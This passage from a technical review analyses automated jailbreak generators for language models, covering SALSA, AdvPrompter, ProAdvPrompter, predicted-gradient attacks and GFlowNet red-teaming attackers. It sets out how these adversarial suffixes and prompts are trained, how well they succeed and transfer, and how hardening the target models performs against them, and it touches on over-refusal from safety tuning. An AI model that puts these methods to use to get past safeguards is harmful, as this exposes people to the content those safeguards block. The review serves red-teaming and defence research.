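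A generator that had only memorized its training set could still beat random draws from it by copying the stronger suffixes more often than the weaker ones. Rajput and Subramanyam's argument that such a generator could at best match random draws is therefore not quite right. Counting how many of SALSA's suffixes were copies would have shown whether it had only memorized.

These targets are not current frontier models. Most date from 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026. SALSA also reached 100% on three newer open models that are not frontier models either, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B. Rajput and Subramanyam ran no other attack on these three and did not report how often the models complied with the bare request. That control matters because Chouldechova and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with most of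 their requests just by repeating them.

### What the speed is worth

SALSA took 0.041 seconds per request to generate 100 suffixes, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus and 367 seconds for a GCG search. It is about 85 times faster than AmpleGCG-Plus because its decoder is a small two-layer recurrent network, while AmpleGCG-Plus runs a language model with billions of parameters.

SALSA's speedup over AmpleGCG-Plus is large as a ratio but saves little time. AmpleGCG-Plus already avoids 99% of GCG's search time, so SALSA saves less than another 1% of that time. The timings also leave out the 100 replies from the target model and the 100 verdicts from the judge. If those took one minute per request, the faster generator would cut the total from about 63.5 seconds to 60. Because SALSA doesn't use the request, an attacker could also generate 100 suffixes once and reuse them for every request.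 Fast generation is more useful when a developer blocks known suffixes and the attacker has to keep producing new ones.

### What human raters noticed

SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus both scored 100% on Mistral-7B, so the judge's scores didn't distinguish them. Four raters also scored the two methods' successful responses to the same 20 requests. SALSA's responses averaged 4.6 out of 5 for relevance and 4.3 for harmfulness, compared with 3.6 and 3.8 for AmpleGCG-Plus. The raters agreed less about how harmful the AmpleGCG-Plus responses were, which would make sense if many of those responses only partly answered the request.

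A binary judge gives a vague answer and a detailed one the same score, so two attacks with equal success rates can differ considerably in the harm they enable. Twenty requests on one model are too few to measure this difference well, but they are enough to show that an attack with a 100% success rate can still leave room for more harmful answers.

Counting a request as a success when any one of 100 replies is flagged also makes false positives by the judge more likely to affect the result. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on many random variations had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request. SALSA could meet a stricter rule on many requests, because on average about five of its 100 suffixes work against Llama-2-13B-Chat. Its measured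 success rate also depends on the judge. On MaliciousInstruct, it was 85% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and 97% with the HarmBench classifier.

### The total variation bound

Rajput and Subramanyam support their approach with a short theorem. Let J(s) be the share of requests on which suffix s works, let p_A be the distribution that picks evenly from the training suffixes, and let p_θ be the generator's distribution. Then

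|average J under p_θ − average J under p_A| ≤ TV(p_θ, p_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of suffixes. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no suffix in common. The theorem is correct because J lies between 0 and 1, so moving 10% of the probability from some suffixes to others can change the average by at most 10 percentage points.

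The trouble is that the distance is large for any generator that writes new suffixes. Suppose a share m of the generator's output copies suffixes in the training set. The training set has probability 1 under p_A and m under p_θ, so

TV(p_θ, p_A) ≥ 1 − m

If one suffix in ten is a copy, the distance is at least 0.9. If the training suffixes also work on 10% of requests on average, the bound allows the generator's average success to be anything from 0 to 100%. The bound guarantees some success only if the distance is below 0.1, which requires more than 90% of the output to be copies. SALSA is supposed to write new suffixes, so the bound is of little use for predicting its success.

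Total variation ignores how similar two suffixes are, so a new suffix that differs from a training suffix by one token counts as completely different. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with uniform distributions on two parallel lines. The total variation distance between them is 1 however close the lines are, and falls to 0 only when the lines coincide. The paper recommends the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

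With that distance, a similar bound holds if J changes by at most K for each token changed. But K may be large for suffixes. If changing one token can reduce a suffix's success from 30% of requests to zero, K is at least 0.3. If a generator's suffixes differ from the training suffixes by an average of four tokens, the bound is then at least 1.2, which again rules out nothing. A useful guarantee would need evidence that suffixes usually still work after small edits.

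The bound also concerns the average success of one suffix, while the main results concern the best of 100. Two generators with the same average can differ greatly over 100 attempts if one keeps producing the same suffixes. The experiments, especially the comparison with random draws from the training set, support SALSA much better than the theorem does.

### How success grows with the number of samples

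Rajput and Subramanyam also varied the number of suffixes per request against Llama-2-13B-Chat. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance of succeeding on every request, the success rate after N suffixes would be 1 − 0.95^N, as shown in the third column below. The last column shows the predicted rate if the chance varies between requests but still averages 5%.

| Suffixes per request | Success found | Same 5% chance for every request | Chance varies by request |
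|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% | 50% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% | 66% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% | 85% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 95% |

Uneven difficulty lowers the curve because extra attempts are wasted on easy requests while many hard ones still fail. Suppose half the requests have an 8% chance of success per suffix and the other half 2%, so the average is still 5%. After 50 suffixes, the attack has succeeded on 98% of the easier half but only 64% of the harder half, or 81% overall. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts on several commercial models. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests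 had a tiny chance of success per attempt.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β (unrelated to the β in SALSA's training objective). The expected success rate is then

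ASR@N = 1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. With 100 attempts per request, their best version predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

The last column of the table uses α = 3 and β = 57, for which the formula reduces to

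ASR@N = 1 − (57 · 58 · 59) / ((57 + N)(58 + N)(59 + N))

These values come from a rough fit to SALSA's results. The fit is within two points of the results at four of the six larger budgets and too low at budgets of 25 and 35. Under this fit, about nine in ten requests have a 1% to 10% chance of success per suffix, so a moderate spread in difficulty is enough to explain most of the gap.

The correlation between attempts also describes this spread. SALSA draws its suffixes independently, but two attempts at the same request share its difficulty, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the fitted curve, this correlation is only 1/(α + β + 1), or about 0.016. A narrow generator would increase it. If SALSA always wrote the same suffix, each request would have a chance of success of either 0 or 1, and the overall success rate would stay at 5% however many times the attacker tried. Rajput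 and Subramanyam point out that the rise to 96% rules out that kind of collapse.

The data are too noisy to say how much the requests differ in difficulty. The 5% comes from five successes in 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Five further runs with 100 suffixes averaged 98.6%, close to the 99.4% that equal difficulty predicts, so much of the gap in the table's last row may be due to chance. AmpleGCG's suffixes also had about a 5% chance of success each, but its shortfall on the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat was clearer. It reached 83% with 50 suffixes and 93% with 100, while equal, independent chances would give about 92% and 99%. Its beam search doesn't draw suffixes independently, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, some requests were much harder than others for AmpleGCG, although it read each request.

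## AdvPrompter: alternating between search and training

AmpleGCG and SALSA learn from searches that ended before training began. Requests that the search never solved contribute no examples, and nothing the attacker model learns can improve the search. AdvPrompter, which Paulus and colleagues released in April 2024, runs the search inside the training loop. For each request, it uses a short search to look for a suffix slightly better than the one the attacker model would write on its own. The attacker model trains on these suffixes, and the next round of searches starts from the improved model.

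AdvPrompter is also trained to produce suffixes that read like ordinary English. A developer can block most GCG suffixes with a filter that rejects improbable text, but a filter strict enough to block fluent suffixes would also reject many real users' prompts.

### The loss

For a request x, a suffix s and an agreeing opening y, AdvPrompter tries to minimize

L(x, s) = −Σₜ (1/t) · log p(yₜ | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − λ · log p_base(s | x)

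The sum is GCG's loss, except that token t of the opening has a weight of 1/t, so the first token counts ten times as much as the tenth. The last term is a readability penalty based on p_base, the probability that an ordinary pretrained language model assigns to the suffix as a continuation of the request. λ sets the penalty's weight.

The weights address the fault that Liao and Sun found in GCG. In the earlier ten-token example, the weighted loss is about 3.0 for the suffix that GCG ranked higher and 1.2 for the one more likely to work, which reverses the ranking. Liao and Sun tried a similar change and it did not solve the problem, so the weights probably help only in part.

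The loss does not measure whether the target model answers the original request. A readable suffix can change what a request means, and the loss is just as low when the target model complies with something harmless.

### The two steps

In the search step, AdvPrompter looks for

s*(x) ≈ the s that minimizes L(x, s) − λ · log p_attacker(s | x)

The added term favours suffixes to which the attacker model already assigns high probability. In practice, the search applies this preference by drawing candidates from the attacker model's own predictions. It builds the suffix one token at a time, drawing 48 candidates for the next token and running the target model on each to get the loss. It carries four partial suffixes forward at once to avoid committing to a bad token early, and returns the best one when they reach 30 tokens.

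The training step uses ordinary fine-tuning to raise the probability that the attacker model assigns to s*(x). The examples come from a replay buffer that favours successful, low-loss suffixes.

Paulus and colleagues derive the two steps from the problem of finding the attacker model whose suffixes have the lowest total loss. This is equivalent to choosing a suffix for every request, under the constraint that each one is exactly what the attacker model generates. They replace the constraint with a penalty on suffixes that are unlikely under the attacker model. The search step then improves the suffixes while the model stays fixed, and the training step improves the model while the suffixes stay fixed. Each training step therefore teaches the model to imitate the suffixes found by search, although the procedure as a whole optimizes the attack objective.

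Restricting the search to likely continuations reduces the computation it needs. One suffix takes about 5,600 evaluations of the target model, compared with 256,000 in the 2023 GCG experiments. Paulus and colleagues compare their search with AutoDAN, an earlier search for readable suffixes that tests about 2,048 candidates per token. They count 48 candidates per token for their own search and report a 40-fold reduction. But their search draws 48 candidates for each of its four partial suffixes, so it tests up to 192 per token, and the reduction is closer to 11-fold.

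The restriction also means that the search is only as good as the attacker model's suggestions. Early in training, the search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN did. As the attacker model improved, the search matched AutoDAN and sometimes did better, which is good evidence that each step improves the other.

### Why not gradients or reinforcement learning

A more direct method would backpropagate the loss through the suffix into the attacker model, but the suffix consists of discrete tokens, which block the gradients. Paulus and colleagues describe a second problem that would remain even if gradients could pass through. The attacker model generates each token based on the earlier ones, so an update that changes an early token also changes the context for every later one. They compare this to a jointed robot arm in which every segment has to react to the movement of the segments before it.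 Training on a finished suffix avoids this problem because the model learns to predict each token given the correct earlier tokens.

The AdvPrompter paper also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning language models. The attacker model wrote a whole suffix and received a higher reward when the target model was more likely to start agreeing. When trained on a single request, PPO found a suffix that jailbroke Vicuna-7B. But on the full training set, the loss fell much less than with the alternating method, and the success rate didn't improve.

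The AdvPrompter paper attributes PPO's failure to sparse rewards, because the attacker model has about 32,000 tokens to choose from at every position and few suffixes work. Sparse rewards can't fully explain the failure, since the reward was based on the loss, which differs between suffixes even when all of them fail. The amount of feedback may matter more. With the settings listed in the paper, PPO scored one suffix per request in each of 40 passes over 312 training requests, or about 12,500 suffixes. The alternating method made ten passes and scored some 17.5 million partial and complete suffixes. PPO's failure here is therefore weak evidence against training attackers with reinforcement learning.

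### Easy and hard targets

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvPrompter on 104 AdvBench requests held out of training. The table gives ASR@10 followed by ASR@1, both scored by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases. All the target models date from 2023.

| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | Universal GCG | Universal AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% / 54.3% | 95.9% / 58.7% | 99.0% / 46.2% | 86.5% / 51.9% |
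| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% / 33.4% | 85.6% / 35.6% | 82.7% / 36.7% | 84.9% / 63.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% / 19.5% | 74.7% / 23.1% | 81.2% / 29.4% | 78.4% / 23.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.7% / 1.0% | 46.1% / 12.5% | 2.1% / 1.0% | 2.1% / 1.0% |

On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter has a small lead with ten attempts, but a single universal AutoDAN suffix works almost twice as often as a single AdvPrompter suffix. On Vicuna-13B, both universal methods do better than AdvPrompter with ten attempts. Adapting the suffix to the request apparently helps little on these targets, as SALSA's results suggest.

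Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder to attack. After ordinary training, the attacker model succeeded on about eight of the 104 requests within ten attempts each, and a warm start raised that to about 48. For the warm start, the researchers ran the search against Vicuna-13B and trained the attacker model on the results before beginning the usual training against Llama-2. This probably helps because the search can choose only among tokens that the attacker model proposes. If none of them makes Llama-2 noticeably more likely to comply, the search produces nothing useful to train on. Training against an easier target first gives the attacker model some working techniques to start from.

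AdvPrompter's lead on Llama-2 is large partly because the universal suffixes it was compared with did so poorly. In Liao and Sun's tests, a universal GCG suffix succeeded on 39% of requests against the same model, compared with 1% in the AdvPrompter tests. The two teams used different requests and settings, and Paulus and colleagues mention testing with safety-enhanced system messages, which may account for some of the gap.

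Extra attempts helped less than they would have if each attempt were independent. AdvPrompter succeeded on 33.4% of requests per attempt against Vicuna-7B and 87.5% within ten attempts, whereas ten independent attempts would have reached 98%. Against Llama-2, the warm-started version succeeded on 12.5% per attempt and 46.1% within ten, compared with 74% for independent attempts. Success against Vicuna-7B levelled off at about ten attempts. Suffixes from the base model, which had no attack training, also succeeded more often with more attempts, so part of any ASR@10 comes from trying varied text.

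AdvPrompter's suffixes were far more natural than GCG's as measured by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. AdvPrompter's suffixes for Vicuna-7B had a perplexity of 12, while GCG's exceeded 90,000. Attacking Llama-2, a harder target, led to stranger text, with a perplexity of 87, or 159 with the warm start. These figures may slightly favour AdvPrompter, because the researchers measured perplexity with Llama-2-7B, which was also AdvPrompter's starting point. Text with low perplexity can still ramble and break off mid-sentence, as many of the suffixes printed in the paper do.

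In a transfer test, the researchers trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B and used its suffixes on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even with a single attempt, these suffixes did better on the GPT models than the universal ones, which had beaten AdvPrompter on Vicuna-13B. AdvPrompter's more adaptable, readable suffixes therefore seem to have transferred better. When Paulus and colleagues presented the work at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, they added a second benchmark, HarmBench, to the abstract and changed its description of the results from state-of-the-art in the 2024 version to "highly competitive".

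### Agreement to a different request

The ten-attempt scores were all 10 to 15 points lower under StrongREJECT, a stricter judge that uses GPT-4 to grade replies from 0 to 1. AdvPrompter's result fell from 87.5% to 72.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 96.1% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B. The StrongREJECT figures are average grades for the best of ten replies, so they aren't quite success rates.

Paulus and colleagues write that the methods kept the same order under both judges, which is true with ten attempts but not with single attempts on Mistral-7B. There, AdvPrompter led universal GCG 54.3% to 46.2% with the phrase list, but GCG led 41.4% to 35.1% with StrongREJECT.

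Di, He and colleagues (2025) found in *ProAdvPrompter* that one reason for the lower scores is that AdvPrompter often learns to add harmless content that changes the request. In one of their examples, the suffix turns a request for bomb-making instructions into a request for a cake recipe. The target model supplies the recipe, and the phrase list counts this as a success. The loss rewards this behaviour, and the readability penalty may further encourage it, because a natural continuation can change a request's meaning more easily than gibberish can.

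In slides on the method, Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed opening "can only go so far" and suggest using a language model as the judge, or searching for a better opening. A judge would fit AdvPrompter's search in principle, because the search only ranks candidates and needs no gradients. But it would take a lot of compute, because the search scores thousands of candidates for every suffix, and the target model would have to generate a full reply to each one for the judge to read. Computing the probability of a given opening takes only one pass through the target model.

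### Recovering the cost of training

Training against a target model with 7 billion parameters took 16 hours and 12 minutes on average, while separate GCG and AutoDAN searches took 21 to 23 minutes per request. By the break-even formula, training saves time overall after 43 to 47 attacks. Measured in GPU-hours, the break-even point is 85 to 95 attacks if each search ran on one GPU.

Paulus and colleagues don't say what hardware the searches used. The search times are averages over all the target models, some of which had 12 or 13 billion parameters. Searches on the smaller models were probably faster, and the true figure is probably somewhat higher. The warm start adds another round of search and training.

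A separate search for each request still succeeds more often per attack. GCG succeeded on 99.1% of Vicuna-7B requests with one suffix each, though these were training requests. AdvPrompter reached 87.5% with ten suffixes per request, but it can write all ten in 10 to 20 seconds.

AdvPrompter compares less favorably with universal search, which took about six hours to produce a single suffix for use on all requests. Fewer than three such searches would fit in AdvPrompter's training time. For an ASR@10 test, Paulus and colleagues ran a new search for each of the ten universal suffixes, which would take nearly 60 hours. Liao and Sun got many attempts with less compute by saving the best suffix at every step of a single search. AdvPrompter's clearest advantages over that method are its readable text and its better transfer to closed models.

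### Training the target model on the attacks

AdvPrompter's speed matters most for safety training, which needs many attacks. Paulus and colleagues used it to write 2,000 attack prompts for each of two target models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. At one or two seconds per prompt, this takes roughly an hour, compared with about 700 hours for separate searches. They paired every prompt with a refusal and fine-tuned the target model on the pairs for one pass.

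| Target model | Requests | ASR@6 before | ASR@6 after | ASR@1 before | ASR@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Training | 95.2% | 2.1% | 67.6% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Validation | 93.3% | 1.9% | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Training | 90.7% | 3.9% | 62.5% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | Validation | 81.8% | 3.8% | 43.3% | 0.9% |

The defence worked as well on validation requests as on training requests, so the target models had learned more than a list of forbidden questions. But the same attacker model wrote the prompts for both training and this test, so the target models could have learned to recognize its style.

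The researchers then retrained AdvPrompter against the hardened models. Its success rate was about a third of what it had been against the originals. For Mistral-7B, a threefold reduction from 58.7% would leave about 20%, compared with the 0% measured with the old attacker. Hardening therefore did reduce the attack's success, but by much less than in the first test. For any model with public weights, an attacker who can train against the hardened version is the more realistic opponent. In a summary for a general audience, Paulus and colleagues call the hardened model "noticeably harder to fool", which fits the second test better than the first. They add in their slides that much better defences are possible and that they had chosen an easy one to explore.

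The AdvPrompter paper checks the fine-tuned models for side effects using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Mistral-7B's score fell only from 59.4% to 59.1%, and Vicuna-7B's from 47.1% to 46.9%. This shows that the models kept their general knowledge, but it does not measure over-refusal. Every fine-tuning example ended in a refusal, so a model could reduce its loss by refusing more often in general, or by refusing any request followed by a rambling sentence. Neither habit would necessarily change its answers to exam questions. A better check would be to give the fine-tuned models harmless requests, some with AdvPrompter-style suffixes, and count the refusals.

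The experiment ran for one round. Paulus and colleagues proposed alternating between training the attacker and the target model, but left this to later work.

### ProAdvPrompter: more practice on hard requests

Di and colleagues kept AdvPrompter's search and added a less compute-intensive stage after it. Before these two stages, their system puts each request into a fixed template that spells out the desired reply, which makes it harder for a suffix to change the subject.

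Exploration repeats AdvPrompter's loop of search and training. The attacker model trains on the best suffix from every search, even if that suffix fails, because a failed suffix that made the target model more likely to agree can still lead to one that works.

In exploitation, the attacker model writes several complete suffixes for each request instead of searching token by token. The target model replies, and a judge picks out the successes. The attacker model trains on the successful suffixes and repeats the process. An optional step also uses the failures, by training the attacker model to prefer a successful suffix over a failed one for the same request.

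Before each round of training in the exploitation stage, a filter removes requests that already have more than a set number of successful suffixes. Suppose 90 easy requests each yield nine successes and 10 hard requests each yield one. The hard requests supply only 10 of the 820 training examples, or about 1%. If the filter removes the easy requests, all the remaining examples come from hard ones. AmpleGCG's filter instead removes suffixes that don't work. Di and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing one component at a time, and found that both the filter and the template improved performance. A strict filter risks leaving very few examples, all from requests on which the attacker model may have succeeded by luck.

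With ten attempts on AdvBench, ProAdvPrompter succeeded on 99.7% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and 97.1% against Llama-3-8B, about twice the rates of earlier trained attackers. Training on Llama-3 also took 20% less time. Part of this success comes from the template. Without a trained suffix, the template succeeded on 99 to 100% of requests against Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B under a rule-based judge, and AdvPrompter did worse on all three. High success rates against those models are therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned anything useful, and the Llama results are the better test.

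The exploitation stage needs only the target model's replies, but exploration needs the probabilities the model assigns to a chosen opening, which commercial services rarely provide for arbitrary text. Later attackers search without these probabilities or any other access to the target model's internals. Their feedback is less informative, because a refusal looks much the same whether the suffix nearly worked or had no effect, while a probability can show the difference.

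### Amortizing one part of a search

A trained model can also speed up a search without replacing it. AutoDAN chooses candidates for each token using the target model's gradients and an ordinary language model's predictions. Paulus and colleagues replaced only this step, using suggestions from a trained AdvPrompter instead. The search then typically needed 48 candidates instead of 512, and one or two rounds per token instead of about four. In a test on 20 requests to Vicuna-7B, it was roughly ten times faster, with a similar or better success rate.

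This method is semi-amortized in Amos's terms, since it still runs some optimization for every request. If it cuts a 23-minute search to about two minutes, it takes about 47 searches to save the 16 hours spent on training, roughly as many as when AdvPrompter replaces the search entirely. In the remaining two minutes, the search can correct the attacker model's mistakes, which matters most on requests where the attacker model fails by itself.

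Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, amortize a still smaller step, the calculation of the gradient. A network computes its output in a forward pass, and the gradient requires a second, backward pass. Their method estimates the gradient from numbers that the forward pass already produces:

ĝ = A · h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the model's internal state at a middle layer, and A and b come from a linear regression on examples whose true gradients are known. The method skips the backward pass and can stop the forward pass partway. Ciosek and colleagues prove that a linear formula is the best possible predictor in an idealized, extremely wide network, but for real networks they show only that it is the best linear predictor. The regression must also be refitted for each new use.

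The first test of predicted gradients used attacks that alter the numbers representing the input tokens. These attacks require control of the model and don't produce text that anyone could type. One of them, the fast gradient sign method, was originally developed for images and changes all those numbers in one step. On Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, it succeeded on 12.6% of test requests with exact gradients and 6.8% with predicted ones. But predicted gradients let it process 60.5 requests per second instead of 5.1, which raised successes per second by 532%, from 0.65 to about 4.1.

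Successes per second is a useful measure for someone with an endless supply of requests. On a fixed list, the faster attack finishes sooner but succeeds on about half as many requests. Repeating it on the same request gives the same result, and adding a random starting point raised the success rate only to 8.1%. Going from one step to ten raised the success rate from 12.6% to 35.6% with exact gradients, but lowered it from 6.8% to 3.9% with predicted gradients, perhaps because the regression was fitted to unaltered inputs and becomes less accurate as the attack moves away from them.

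Ciosek and colleagues also apply predicted gradients to GCG, where they can save less computation. GCG uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then runs the target model on every candidate it samples. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so in a step that tests 512 candidates, the whole gradient calculation accounts for less than 1% of the computation. It may take a larger share of the running time because GPUs process big batches more efficiently. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG did just as well with random proposals, at least for prompt injection, so a less accurate gradient may do little harm. To make GCG much faster, a predictor would have to reduce the number of candidates it tests, as AdvPrompter does for AutoDAN.

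## GFlowNet attackers and Active Attacks: keeping attacks diverse

AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter start from a harmful request and write a suffix for it. Other attackers, such as the question writer of Perez and colleagues, write the whole prompt, so they also choose the subject. Developers can use these attackers to find which kinds of harmful replies a target model gives, and then train the model to refuse the prompts that led to those replies. An attacker that keeps exploiting one weakness is of little use for this, even if it succeeds every time, because it reveals only that weakness.

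### Why maximizing reward leads to mode collapse

Suppose an attacker can write only three attacks, A, B and C, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so it favors writing A every time, because any probability given to B or C lowers the average.

Training pushes in this direction from the start. If the attacker begins by writing each attack a third of the time, the average reward is 3.3. A typical update makes attacks that score above the average more likely and the others less likely, so B becomes rarer even though it works. As A becomes more common, the average rises towards 6 and B falls further below it.

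A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different goal. It learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward.

| Attack | Reward | Share under maximization | Share under proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 100% | 60% |
| B | 3 | 0% | 30% |
| C | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Average reward | | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Ten draws from the proportional attacker include all three attacks 63% of the time. If the developer then blocks A, the maximizing attacker has no working attacks left, while 40% of the proportional attacker's output is unaffected. Before the block, however, the proportional attacker's average reward is lower than the maximizing attacker's.

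*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this kind of narrowing in three training runs that rewarded only success. It defined diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. After 24 updates, the attackers had kept 61 to 63% of their original diversity, and their first-attempt success rate against the original target model had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

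The target model was also learning in those runs, which may have left fewer attacks that worked, but this probably wasn't the main reason the attacker narrowed. In a follow-up experiment, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that the attacker narrowed sooner against a fixed target model. After 12 updates, it kept 50% of its diversity, compared with 89% when the target was also learning. In both cases, attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 points more often than attacks that resembled an earlier failure, so rewarding success pulls the attacker towards what it has already found. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures could easily change.

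Researchers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In theory, this is enough to prevent a complete collapse, because the best policy under the penalty is

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ)

where p_ref is the starting model, r(x) is the reward for prompt x and λ is the weight of the penalty. This formula also spreads probability over many attacks, and a GFlowNet can have exactly the same target. The practical difference therefore lies mostly in how well each method reaches that target during training.

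### How a GFlowNet learns to sample in proportion

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, first applied GFlowNets to this problem, in work presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. The attacker writes a prompt x, the target model replies several times, and a toxicity classifier scores each reply from 0 to 1. The reward is

R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

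T(x) is the geometric mean of the toxicity scores. The second factor is higher for natural text, and β and γ control how sharply the reward differs between prompts.

β determines how much the method differs from maximization. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the toxicity score to the tenth power. A prompt that scores 0.9 then has about 58 times the toxicity reward of one that scores 0.6. If the rewards of 6, 3 and 1 were raised to the tenth power, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write A 99.9% of the time.

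The attacker learns by minimizing the trajectory balance loss,

L(x) = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. Z is 10 in the example. For real text, nobody can add up the rewards of all prompts, so training estimates Z along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every prompt only when p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is proportional sampling.

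This equation has to hold for each prompt, no matter how the prompt was found, so the attacker can learn from old attacks in a replay buffer and from prompts sampled with extra randomness. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that failed in the AdvPrompter experiments, needs fresh samples from the current attacker, so it can't easily reuse a rare successful attack.

### Retraining on the attacks that pass a filter

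GFlowNet training alone gave poor results against target models with safety training. Only 11.6% of the attacker's prompts succeeded against Gemma-2B, a small Google model from 2024. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes were too rare to guide training. The balance between toxicity and naturalness was also hard to set. In their example, three grammatical prompts have nearly perfect toxicity scores, but their log-probabilities under the reference model are −83, −88 and −26. With γ = 1, as in their experiments, the attacker should write the third prompt more than 10^24 times as often as either of the others.

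Their solution is to treat the first phase as exploration. They save the prompts the attacker writes during training and keep those that meet minimum levels of toxicity and naturalness. They then discard the trained attacker and fine-tune the starting model to imitate these prompts. Every prompt that passes counts equally, whatever its reward. In the three-attack example, a minimum reward of 2 would remove C and leave A and B with half the examples each.

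But the filter treats different wordings of the same attack as different prompts, so if the first phase finds a thousand versions of A and ten of B, the retrained attacker will still write mostly A.

The table shows the success rates of attackers trained against Gemma-2B, first on that model and then on three models they were not trained against. REINFORCE is a basic reward-maximizing algorithm, and the PPO attacker received a bonus for novel prompts.

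| Attacker | Gemma-2B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first phase only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both phases | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on the model it trained against, but it produced almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on Mistral-7B and on none of the other nine models in the transfer test. Varied attacks reduce the risk of such an all-or-nothing result. PPO's zero is less informative because its attacker never found a successful prompt to learn from.

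In another transfer test, 65% of prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded against GPT-4o. All these models date from 2023 or 2024. Diversity remained high as success increased. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker built on the small GPT-2 model succeeded 81% of the time. The average cosine distance between its prompts was 0.83, where 0 means their embeddings point in the same direction. A larger attacker model succeeded 93% of the time, with the same average distance.

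Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the second phase took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first. To attack a new target model, Lee and colleagues rescored the saved prompts on that model and repeated only the second phase. This worked better than using the old attacker unchanged, and it greatly reduces the number of attacks needed to break even on each additional target.

For the safety-tuning test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2B per attacker, using 1,024 of that attacker's prompts paired with refusals. The two-phase attacker succeeded on only 3.75% of prompts against the copy trained on its own attacks, but on more than 80% against the copies trained on other attackers' prompts. So training on the broad attacks protected against the narrow ones, but not vice versa. As in the first test of AdvPrompter's defence, though, the 3.75% comes from an attacker that was not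 retrained against the hardened model.

A separate team has since reproduced the basic gain on newer models. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-1.7B attacker against Gemma-3-4B. Its success rate rose from 8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 79% after both GFlowNet phases, and average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, which they still consider too high. Their Turkish attackers wrote prompts that were more like one another than those of the English attackers, and lost much more of their success on the larger Gemma-3-12B.

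### Stable-GFlowNet and noisy rewards

A poor estimate of Z can destabilize the first phase. If the estimate is 5 when the true total is 10, attack A's target probability becomes 6/5, or 120%, and every attack in the batch looks too rare. These errors cancel out over many of the attacker's own samples, but they add noise in a small batch. They don't cancel out for replayed attacks, so training makes those attacks more likely than they should be.

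Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

L(x₁, x₂) = (log[p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

A should be twice as likely as B whatever the value of Z, because A's reward is twice as high. Kwon and colleagues prove that the new loss has the same ideal solution as the old one.

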